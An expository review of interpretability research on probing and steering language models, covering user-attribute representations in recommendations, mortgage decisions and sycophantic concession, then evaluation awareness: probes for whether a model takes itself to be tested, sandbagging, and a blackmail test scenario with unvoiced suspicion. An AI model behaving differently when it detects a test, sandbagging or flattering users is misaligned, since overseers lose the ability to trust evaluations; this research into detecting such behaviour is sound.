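In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's vector by a matrix W, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores to probabilities. Applying W directly to a middle layer often gives nonsense, because later layers would still have transformed the vector. The J-lens approximates what those layers do. It measures how a small change to each entry of the activation at layer l changes each entry at the final layer, and averages the results over many texts into a matrix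 J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the probabilities for an activation h are

q = softmax(W J h)

where softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The researcher then lists words related to the property of interest. The activation's loudness for that property is the logarithm of the total probability of those words:

loudness = log(sum of q over the listed words)

If the list contains only "left", "right" and "up", and their probabilities at one token are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the loudness there is log 0.04, or about −3.2. At another token, where the probabilities total 0.001, the loudness is about −6.9, so the first token is the better place to look for information about direction.

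Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two models that reasoned through small mazes. At each token, they probed for the move the model would make if its reasoning stopped there. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens was right 75% of the time at the 20 loudest tokens of each piece of reasoning and 66% at random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The pattern persisted after they removed every direction word and its neighbours, so it is not explained only by tokens where the model has just written a word like "left". Loudness for words about the maze's layout didn't predict how accurately the probes identified direction.

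Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. On loud tokens, the probe scored 80% at layer 15, the loudest layer, and 82% at layer 17, the best one. Picking a middle layer would have worked about as well. The J-lens also couldn't replace the probe. When Dimofte and colleagues used it to predict the move directly at layer 15, it was right only 27% of the time.

The J-lens experiments didn't test user attributes, which may be harder to read. The J-lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so its readings for words like "she", "husband" and "woman" could be high wherever the model is about to mention any woman, including the user's sister. The readings could also be low at a token from which a probe would easily read the user's gender, because chatbots often avoid stating it. In Llama-2-Chat, for example, the last two layers replaced a correct guess with a noncommittal answer.

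## Does the model act on what can be read?

A probe may read a user's income correctly even when the model would recommend the same hotel to anyone. Later layers respond to an activation only through weighted sums of its entries. If the probe reads along a direction w, and the weight vectors for all of those sums are perpendicular to w, moving the activation along w does not change the answer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that some readable information is left over from earlier processing. Other information serves a different purpose. For example, the copies of story characters' traits described in the previous section helped a model keep track of the characters' order, but not answer questions about their traits.

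In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes on small transformers could read how deeply a bracket was nested, how far apart brackets were in the nested structure, and which open bracket came last. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the models' performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it.

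A model can also represent a distinction but reverse it in its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and tested each model before and after chat training. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did classifiers that used only word sequences. The models' own answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more likely to come from an AI. Chat training made this slightly worse on average, but it helped when the models judged whether negated statements were true. On that task, probes were nearly perfect on every model, but several models answered poorly until they had chat training.

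### Removing a property

One test of whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the activations and see what gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the direction it had found:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Here u is the unit vector in the probe's direction, so the activation's component along u becomes zero. A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's final step then predicted the word at each position from what remained.

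Deleting hundreds of directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
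| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the 45 tags again as an extra input and retrained the final steps, accuracy returned to 92.7%, so losing the tags caused most of the drop in accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind.

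Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions when the input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT made slight use of the information there. They also suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

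### Steering and its controls

Steering adds to the activation instead of deleting from it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v represents the property, and α sets the strength of the push. A common choice for v is the average activation for one group minus the average for another. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lists several well-known steering methods that use this formula.

A test of whether the model uses what a probe detects has to measure the model's answers, not the probe's score. Adding αw to the activations, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's score by α‖w‖² whether or not the model uses w. Neplenbroek and colleagues steered with their probes' weights to counteract stereotypes, and report that this moved the model's representation of the user towards the right group. They also had the models answer questions for which the user's demographics matter, and those answers are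 better evidence of whether the models use the representation.

Even a changed answer may only mean that a large change to the activations disrupted the model. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length as v instead. In d dimensions, the cosine between v and a random vector typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for the 4,096-dimensional activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The random vector therefore moves the activation just as far but adds almost nothing along v.

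Random vectors also change answers, as in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction lowered the frequency of the story events under study by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 at twice the strength. The probe's direction had a much larger effect. Without the random direction as a control, though, some of the disruption would have been counted as evidence that the model uses the probe's direction.

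*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used two stricter controls. To check whether the way of building the vector produces the effect, it used vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. To check for general disruption, it used vectors adjusted to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. All the controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors had a clear effect.

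Even if a steering vector has a larger effect than a random vector, the effect may not be specific to what the vector represents. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for a task had an effect of 0.54 on Qwen, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but three other meaningful vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. On Llama, only the vector for the task worked. Experiments that steer towards "educated" should therefore also steer towards "older" or "wealthy" for comparison.

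### Why the best probe for reading may steer badly

Chen and colleagues trained reading probes on activations at the end of an appended sentence about the user, and control probes on activations at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes were better at changing the chatbot's replies.

The likely reason is that the model is preparing different outputs at the two positions. After the appended sentence, it is about to name the attribute, so the reading probe can use anything that favours "female" over "male" as the next word. At the end of the user's message, the model is preparing a reply, so a direction learned there is more likely to affect replies.

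Accuracy and steering can also diverge because a probe may use entries that have nothing to do with the attribute. Suppose an activation has two entries:

h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

Suppose an activation has two entries, (s + n, n), where s is 1 for women and −1 for men, and n is the formality of the message. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads gender perfectly, because subtracting the second entry cancels the formality. But gender affects only the first entry, and steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second, so it changes what the model represents about formality as well as gender.

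### From the cue to the answer

Steering tests only the second half of the path from a user's words to the model's answer. Mediation analysis covers the whole path by asking how much of a cue's effect passes through the internal representation. Let Y be the answer, and let m₁ and m₀ be the representation with and without the cue. Then

total effect = Y(cue, m₁) − Y(no cue, m₀)

indirect effect = Y(no cue, m₁) − Y(no cue, m₀)

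Suppose mentioning a private jet raises the price of the hotel a chatbot suggests from $150 to $350. An experimenter removes the jet from the prompt but copies in the representation of income from the run that mentioned it. If the suggested hotel now costs $300, the indirect effect through that representation is $150, or three quarters of the $200 total effect.

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how cues in a conversation affect a model's representation of the user, and how that representation affects its answers, in several open models. The researchers trained probes on role-played conversations and deleted single words from the user's messages to measure how much each word changed the probes' readings. They also edited the activations along the probes' directions while the models responded to 120 requests. These edits had the same effects as stating the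 user's attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested more expensive items.

A gradual rise in price is hard to explain as disruption, which would more likely make prices erratic. But measuring separately how a cue moves the representation and how the representation affects the price doesn't show that the cue changes the price. The cue may move the representation only slightly, while the price changes only after a much larger push. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and come with confounding variables.

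### Film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, started from cues in the conversation. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched five-turn conversations. The topics stayed the same within each set, but the user's messages contained either neutral details or cues to one of nine groups, such as Black users, women or children, without naming the group. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

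They ran these through five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and measured how far the cues had moved the activation at the last token of the request:

signal = ‖h(cued) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

They averaged this over the ten layers where copying the cued activation into the neutral run best reproduced the cued run's next-token probabilities. They then compared the signal with how much the recommended films' plot summaries differed, and with how the share of films that GPT-4o labeled as associated with the group changed.

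Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White changed none. For these two groups, the signal's correlation with the two measures ranged from 0.39 to 0.85. The highest correlation in the main experiment was 0.87, for Llama with cues that the user was Asian, and many correlations for weaker cues were close to zero.

These correlations don't establish that the signal is about race or age, because the model computes its recommendations partly from this activation. A larger difference in the activation will therefore tend to produce a larger difference in the recommended films, whatever the activation difference represents.

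The removal experiment tells us more. Yan and colleagues averaged the difference between cued and neutral activations for each attribute, scaled it to length 1 and subtracted it during generation:

h′ = h − α(u·h)u

With α = 1, this removes the component along u completely, as in amnesic probing. With α = 5, it turns a component of size c into −4c, which is closer to steering in the opposite direction. They tested three of the models on conversations with cues to two attributes at once. The table shows the change in the share of films associated with the target attribute for five of their 18 tests. A change of −0.2 means one fewer such film out of five.

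| Model and target (other cue) | Exact removal | Best strength tried | Asking the model to ignore the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, race (age) | −0.059 | −0.130 | −0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B, race (gender) | −0.019 | −0.092 | −0.044 |
| Mistral-7B, gender (race) | −0.009 | −0.169 | +0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, race (gender) | −0.017 | −0.030 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B, gender (race) | +0.027 | +0.014 | −0.076 |

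For Qwen, exact removal had a real but small effect, about a third of a film at most. Moving the activation by the same amount in random directions slightly raised the share of race-associated films. For Mistral, nearly all of the reduction came from overshooting. Removal significantly reduced the target films in seven of the 18 tests, and in three of those seven it left the films associated with the other attribute unchanged. Asking the model to ignore the attribute sometimes worked better than removal and sometimes had the opposite effect.

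Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a user's inferred identity from the topic of the cues. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because Kwanzaa and those films share a subject. Removing the signal would reduce such recommendations in either case.

### Conceding to users who seem educated

A blog post from August 2026, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, used Chen and colleagues' published materials to test whether Llama-2-13B-Chat sticks to a correct answer, which shouldn't depend on the user. In each of 1,000 school maths problems, the model had answered correctly and the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter steered the model's representation of the user's education and counted how often the model gave in. A smaller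 follow-up tested cases where the model was wrong and the user was right.

| Steering | Accepted the user's wrong answer | Accepted the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards uneducated | 39% | 64% |
| Random vector of equal size | no change | 85% |

Without steering, the model accepted the user's correct answers 24 points more often than wrong ones. Steering towards "educated" reduced this gap to 2.5 points, with the model accepting the user's answers almost regardless of whether they were right. Steering towards "uneducated" left the gap at 25 points but made the model accept both correct and wrong answers less often, so a less educated user would have more trouble getting a mistake corrected.

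The two pushes had opposite effects and the random one had none, which is good evidence that this direction influences how readily Llama concedes. It's less clear that the direction represents education. On the role-played conversations, the education probes did no better than word counts, so they may have learned a style of writing. The post also didn't compare education with other attributes, and steering towards "older" or "wealthy" might have made the model concede just as often. The experiment tested one old model and didn't include users who actually seemed educated. Including such users would show whether the signal is strong enough to affect how often the model concedes without a push.

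### Steering a signal that the model ignores

Successful steering doesn't show that a model normally uses the signal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. One name in each pair suggested a Black applicant and the other a White applicant. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

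The activations did differ by race, and the average difference grew steadily until the second-to-last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and steered the model's activations towards the average for Black-associated names. At some middle layers, the strongest steering turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. That steering was 40 times the average difference between the two groups, far larger than any change the names themselves caused.

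Steering in the opposite direction had little effect, which suggests that the size of the steering vector alone doesn't explain the denials. Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with the difference between two sets of names associated with the same race, and this changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, and the paper doesn't mention lengthening them to match. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering mainly affected applications with Black-associated names instead, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reliably change decisions.

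This hidden sensitivity still matters because other changes can bring it out. Another language model searched for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective one was to judge applicants' "social credibility", including from their names. With that instruction, Gemma approved 38% of applicants with White-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names.

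### Survey answers that barely depend on the group

Robbani's study of survey predictions, in which a probe beat the model's own answers, is the most detailed evidence against the model using what can be read from its activations. It covers 169 groups of Americans, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus. For every pair of groups, Robbani measured the difference between their real survey answers and the distance between their representations in Mistral-7B's activations. At the best attention heads, the rank correlation between the two measures reached about 0.63 on data not used to choose the head. Groups with similar representations therefore tend to have similar opinions.

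The model hardly used this when predicting answers. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, changing group A to group B, and measured

gain = distance(prediction for A, real answers of B) − distance(prediction for B, real answers of B)

The average gain was about 0.004 and the average prediction error was about 0.37, so the swap moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points.

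The 2% figure understates how much identity affects the model's answers. Most of the error has little to do with groups. For groups defined by age and party, averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the model. A model could therefore reproduce every difference between groups and still reduce its error only modestly. The gain also counts only movement towards the right answer, so it could miss a strong but mistaken stereotype. In the age example, the model reproduced about 15% of the real difference, which is still low.

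Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's to look for the layers where identity affects the answer. Copying all 32 attention heads in layer 11 had a reliable effect for only one of six kinds of group, race combined with political ideology, where it produced 42% of the effect of swapping the whole identity. But the activations for that kind of group were among the worst matches to real opinions. For age combined with party, where the match was best, the effect wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Copying only the head that best matched real opinions never helped. Most of these experiments tested one layer at a time, so Robbani can't rule out that the model spreads the information over several layers.

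Part of the explanation may be that the arrangement becomes less faithful when the prompt includes a survey question. For groups defined by education and income, the correlation at the main head fell from 0.67 on prompts containing only the identity to 0.10 on prompts that also included a question. But even on prompts with a question, a more faithful arrangement didn't predict a larger effect on the answers.

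These prompts name the group whose opinions the model must predict, so they don't test what a chatbot does with an attribute it has inferred about its own user. Robbani also took the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and these answers can differ from what a model writes in free text.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tests differ. Steering can show what a model would do if a signal were stronger than any conversation makes it, as in the mortgage experiment. The same limitation applies to the experiments on maths problems and item prices, and to the steering by Choi and colleagues described earlier. The experiments on films, mortgages and surveys also compared answers when only the text changed. Those comparisons are better evidence about ordinary use, but their results still disagree.

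Differences between the models probably don't fully explain the different results. A chat version of Mistral-7B changed its film recommendations for six of the nine groups, but in another chat version of the same model, swapping the whole identity changed the survey predictions by only 3.9% of their error.

The task probably matters more. Almost any five films are an acceptable answer, so a small preference can decide which ones the model lists. A mortgage application includes a credit score and an income that largely determine the decision, and developers train chat models not to discriminate by race. Career advice falls between the two, and GPT-5 leaned towards gender stereotypes there when the prompt mentioned only a sport.

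*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways. Cues vary in how strongly they suggest the group, and they come with other features of language. Yan and colleagues' cues were foods, hobbies and cultural references, which are relevant to choosing a film even if the model infers nothing about who the user is. A name on a mortgage application, by contrast, is irrelevant to whether the applicant can repay.

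The best evidence so far that a model acts on a readable signal without steering comes from Qwen's film recommendations. Removing the signal exactly affected the recommendations in a way that equally large random changes did not. Repeating that experiment with names as the only cue would largely separate the effect of the user's identity from that of the topic. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showed that a first name alone can change which sport a model suggests, but they didn't test whether removing the gender signal made the suggestions more alike.

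## Can activations show whether a model takes itself to be tested or in real use?

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave with real users. The prediction fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two. It might refuse a dangerous request only when the request looks staged, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging). Researchers call the ability to distinguish, internally or in words, between being tested and being used evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

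Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test raises that possibility, so the answer doesn't show whether the model would have taken the prompt for a test without being asked. A probe on the activations avoids this problem because it doesn't require asking the question.

### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built their main probe from pairs of very short conversations. In a typical pair, the user asks whether the assistant is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The assistant picks A in one conversation and B in the other. Each letter was the "testing" answer half the time across the dataset, so the letter alone did not indicate which answer the assistant had given. The probe's direction v is the average activation at the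 "testing" answers minus the average at the "real use" answers. To score a new prompt, they scaled v to length 1 and averaged v·h over all tokens, where h is the activation at each token.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on different data, 400 prompts from the public Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as a test or real use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. A probe built from that dataset did only slightly better, at 0.829. They chose the best of 80 layers by its score on the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably a little high. They also didn't measure how well the prompts' words alone could separate tests from real use.

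On four sets of prompts for studying deception, the probe classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar. If these readings are right, the model represents many safety tests as artificial. But the probe also classified some real requests as tests, such as one to find the non-repeating numbers in a list. Such requests resemble benchmark questions, so the probe may have been responding to what a prompt looks like.

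Instructing the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. But the model was sandbagging because it had been told to, so its behaviour may not have depended on whether it took the questions for a test.

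### Quiz format or test context?

Benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, such as four lettered options, and real requests seldom do. A probe trained to separate the two may therefore only be detecting the template. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity* (Devbunova, 2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with four groups of prompts that vary format and context separately.

| Format | Test context | Real-use context |
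|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths | Real user requests rewritten as quiz questions |
| Casual | Opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark | Real user requests as written |

The real requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users. Another language model rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. For example, a request for help with a carpet stain might become a question with four possible remedies.

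Devbunova trained a standard probe to distinguish the benchmark questions from the unaltered requests, using 1,076 prompts of each kind with matching lengths. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 classified a prompt as a test.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue lines | Real requests | Real requests as quiz questions |
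|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe mistook nearly all the rewritten requests for tests, and results were almost the same at the other layers. When the rewriting made requests academic in tone but left out the quiz structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formality doesn't explain the errors. Some early rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

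The 94.5% figure shows that the standard probe is wrong about where the requests came from. The probe may still be right about how the model sees them, since the model could also mistake a four-option question for a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to classify Devbunova's prompts. The same Llama model correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the real requests in benchmark format, so it made the same error as the probe.

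Training on all four groups reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the context, but it was tested on new prompts from the same four groups, so it could have succeeded by recognising the sources. It classified all the casual test prompts as tests, even though these are single opening lines of dialogue that contain little to suggest a test. It may have learned to recognise lines from that benchmark, much as the probes in Suh and Chang's experiment recognised which collection a chat came from. A better check would use tests and real requests from sources the probe was not trained on.

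Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe on pairs with the same format, so its direction didn't come from a contrast between quizzes and chats. But the probe may still respond to format, and the prompts they tested it on were not matched for format. Devbunova's results also come from a single small model. If the conclusion in the title of a later paper, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), is right, the format problem is worst in small models.

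### Readings, answers and behaviour

Nayan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in several ways across 37 open models. When asked whether a conversation transcript came from a test or real use, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, where format doesn't help distinguish tests from real use, the best score fell to 0.622.

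They also rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset without changing their meaning. Even a neutral paraphrase made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate at telling tests from real use. For Gemma 2 9B, rewriting lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is worse than guessing. Yet a probe trained on the model's activations from the original prompts still separated test prompts from real-use prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every kind of rewrite.

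Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the context independently of format, but a paraphrase also keeps the subject of a prompt. If the tests in this dataset tend to have different subjects from the real requests, a probe that detects subjects would also stay accurate on paraphrased prompts. The probe that reached 0.98 was trained on the dataset's own prompts, so it could have learned these differences. Probes built from separate contrasting pairs reached at most 0.86.

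Nayan and colleagues compared the different measures across models to find out whether they reflect one ability. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, with the models that best distinguished tests from real use in their answers being the least affected by how a harmful request was framed (−0.79). How well a model's answers distinguished the two had almost no relation to how well a probe did (−0.11). With about 35 models, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.34 wouldn't be significant, so modest relationships remain possible. Still, a high probe score is a poor guide to whether a model will recognise a test when asked.

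Framing changed how models behaved. Across 2,587 pairs of tasks, a small DeepSeek model flatly refused 16.5% of those it was told were real and 10.7% of those it was told were hypothetical. In another test, 35 models complied with 18.0% of standard harmful requests in their original form, 12.2% when the requests were introduced as a real situation, and 13.2% when the introduction mentioned a grader. Both introductions made the models more cautious, which doesn't fit the idea that models behave well only when they are being tested.

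Steering at a single layer hardly changed how well three models distinguished tests from real use. Steering at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once made that model worse at the task and affected its responses to harmful requests, while random vectors did neither. Steering towards "real use" made the responses safer and steering towards "test" made them riskier, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that hides bad behaviour during tests. Nayan and colleagues conclude that steering has to cover several layers, but they used different models in the two experiments, so the models may partly explain the difference in results.

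Heidari and colleagues did get an effect by steering one layer at a time, though they steered more strongly and used a different measure. They had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each reply stated that the model was being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. At the best layer, steering towards "test" raised the average rating by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B but by only 0.2 for Olmo3-32B.

Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's replies to prompts from an honesty benchmark had a rating of 0. The probes' scores hardly predicted which replies would be exceptions. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. There was little variation to predict, since all the prompts came from one benchmark and nearly all the ratings were the same. Still, using these probes and reading the replies for stated suspicions evidently can't replace each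 other.

### Do larger models show more of it?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. It applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and measured awareness as

strength = |AUROC − 0.5|

using the best layer of each model. An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one of 0.7, although it means that the probe usually ranks the two groups the wrong way round. The main analysis also left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend. The paper gives possible contamination with benchmark data as the reason.

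*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and included Qwen. The table shows the highest AUROC in any layer.

| Family | AUROC by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.71 (0.5B), 0.79 (1.5B), 0.79 (3B), 0.69 (7B), 0.75 (14B), 0.73 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.76 (2B), 0.66 (9B), 0.59 (27B) |
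| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 (1B), 0.69 (3B) |

The score does not rise steadily with model size in any of these families, and in Gemma it falls. Manek found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts. The most readable layer was near the top of the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models but among the first few layers of the 14B and 32B models. Probing the same relative depth in every model would therefore mix up a change in location with a change in strength.

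In Nayan and colleagues' study, the models' own answers improved slightly with size, gaining about 0.07 in AUROC for a tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions had a larger effect, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

Heidari and colleagues measured the signal at several stages of training in Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from each of those stages. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator. The probes could already separate tests from real chats in the base model, which has only learned to predict text. They became much better after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and then stayed about the same. The probes' directions from the later stages were almost identical to one another (cosines of at least 0.998), but differed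 more from those in the base model (0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B one).

A base model's training text includes both exam questions and chats, and telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. The signal in a base model therefore needn't represent the model's own situation. Fine-tuning may connect that signal to how the model replies as an assistant, but a higher AUROC doesn't show that it does.

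### Suspicions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text, can also be used to look for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one during safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude didn't blackmail him, and in the example they show, its written reasoning never mentions a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

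To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had another model check the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions had such signs. The checker agreed with the researchers' own judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. The rates below are from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

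| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Internal programming sessions with Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, Claude never said it suspected a test. Both Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected that topic. The researchers treated 5% as roughly the highest rate that error could produce. Rates were higher than that on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Claude never voiced a suspicion.

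Researchers can't verify these rates directly, because they know which transcripts came from tests but not whether Claude thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three changes that should raise or lower Claude's suspicion, and checked whether the measured rate moved in the expected direction.

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was generally higher on evaluations than in real conversations.
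- **Steering.** They built a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound like real requests. A bare chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

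These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but they are weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect what Claude takes its situation to be. The realistic versions also removed much of the benchmark format, which could have lowered the rate for the reason Devbunova identified. The steering vector may also encode testing as a topic, in which case the descriptions would mention tests whether or not Claude took itself to be in one.

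The 26% isn't a level of confidence either. It is the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 descriptions was positive, and that number depends heavily on the 50. If each description had an independent probability q of being wrongly positive, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

If q is only 0.5%, this is 22%. The rate in real conversations shows that q is far lower there, but it could be higher on SWE-bench. The researchers counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. The model writing the descriptions began as a copy of Claude and might recognise a famous benchmark by itself. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than Claude's written reasoning revealed, because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant sentence.

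Another way around the missing ground truth is to train a model whose recognition of tests can be observed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned to output a marker when it recognised a test, so that researchers could check whether probes predict the marker. The best of ten trained probes, which read the activation just before the model began to reason, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built by contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One of these directions reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but did worse than chance on real chats, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another. This is the closest check so far on whether such probes detect recognition, and most of them failed it, though the special training may have changed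 how this model represents tests.

### Is the conversation high-stakes?

Other properties of the setting are easier to label because they don't depend on what the model takes to be true. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trains probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could cause significant harm, such as those about medical or investment decisions. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, but most of the six test datasets contain text by real people.

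The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that classify the text directly. They also needed about a million times less compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless conversations trigger a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If only 1 conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 70% of the conversations the probe flagged would be harmless. The researchers therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases.

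Single words sometimes misled the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Jokes lowered its score on serious requests, and so did placing a harmful request after a harmless one. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped the cases it labelled ambiguous, so the probes would probably do worse on a random sample of real conversations. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the probes noticeably.

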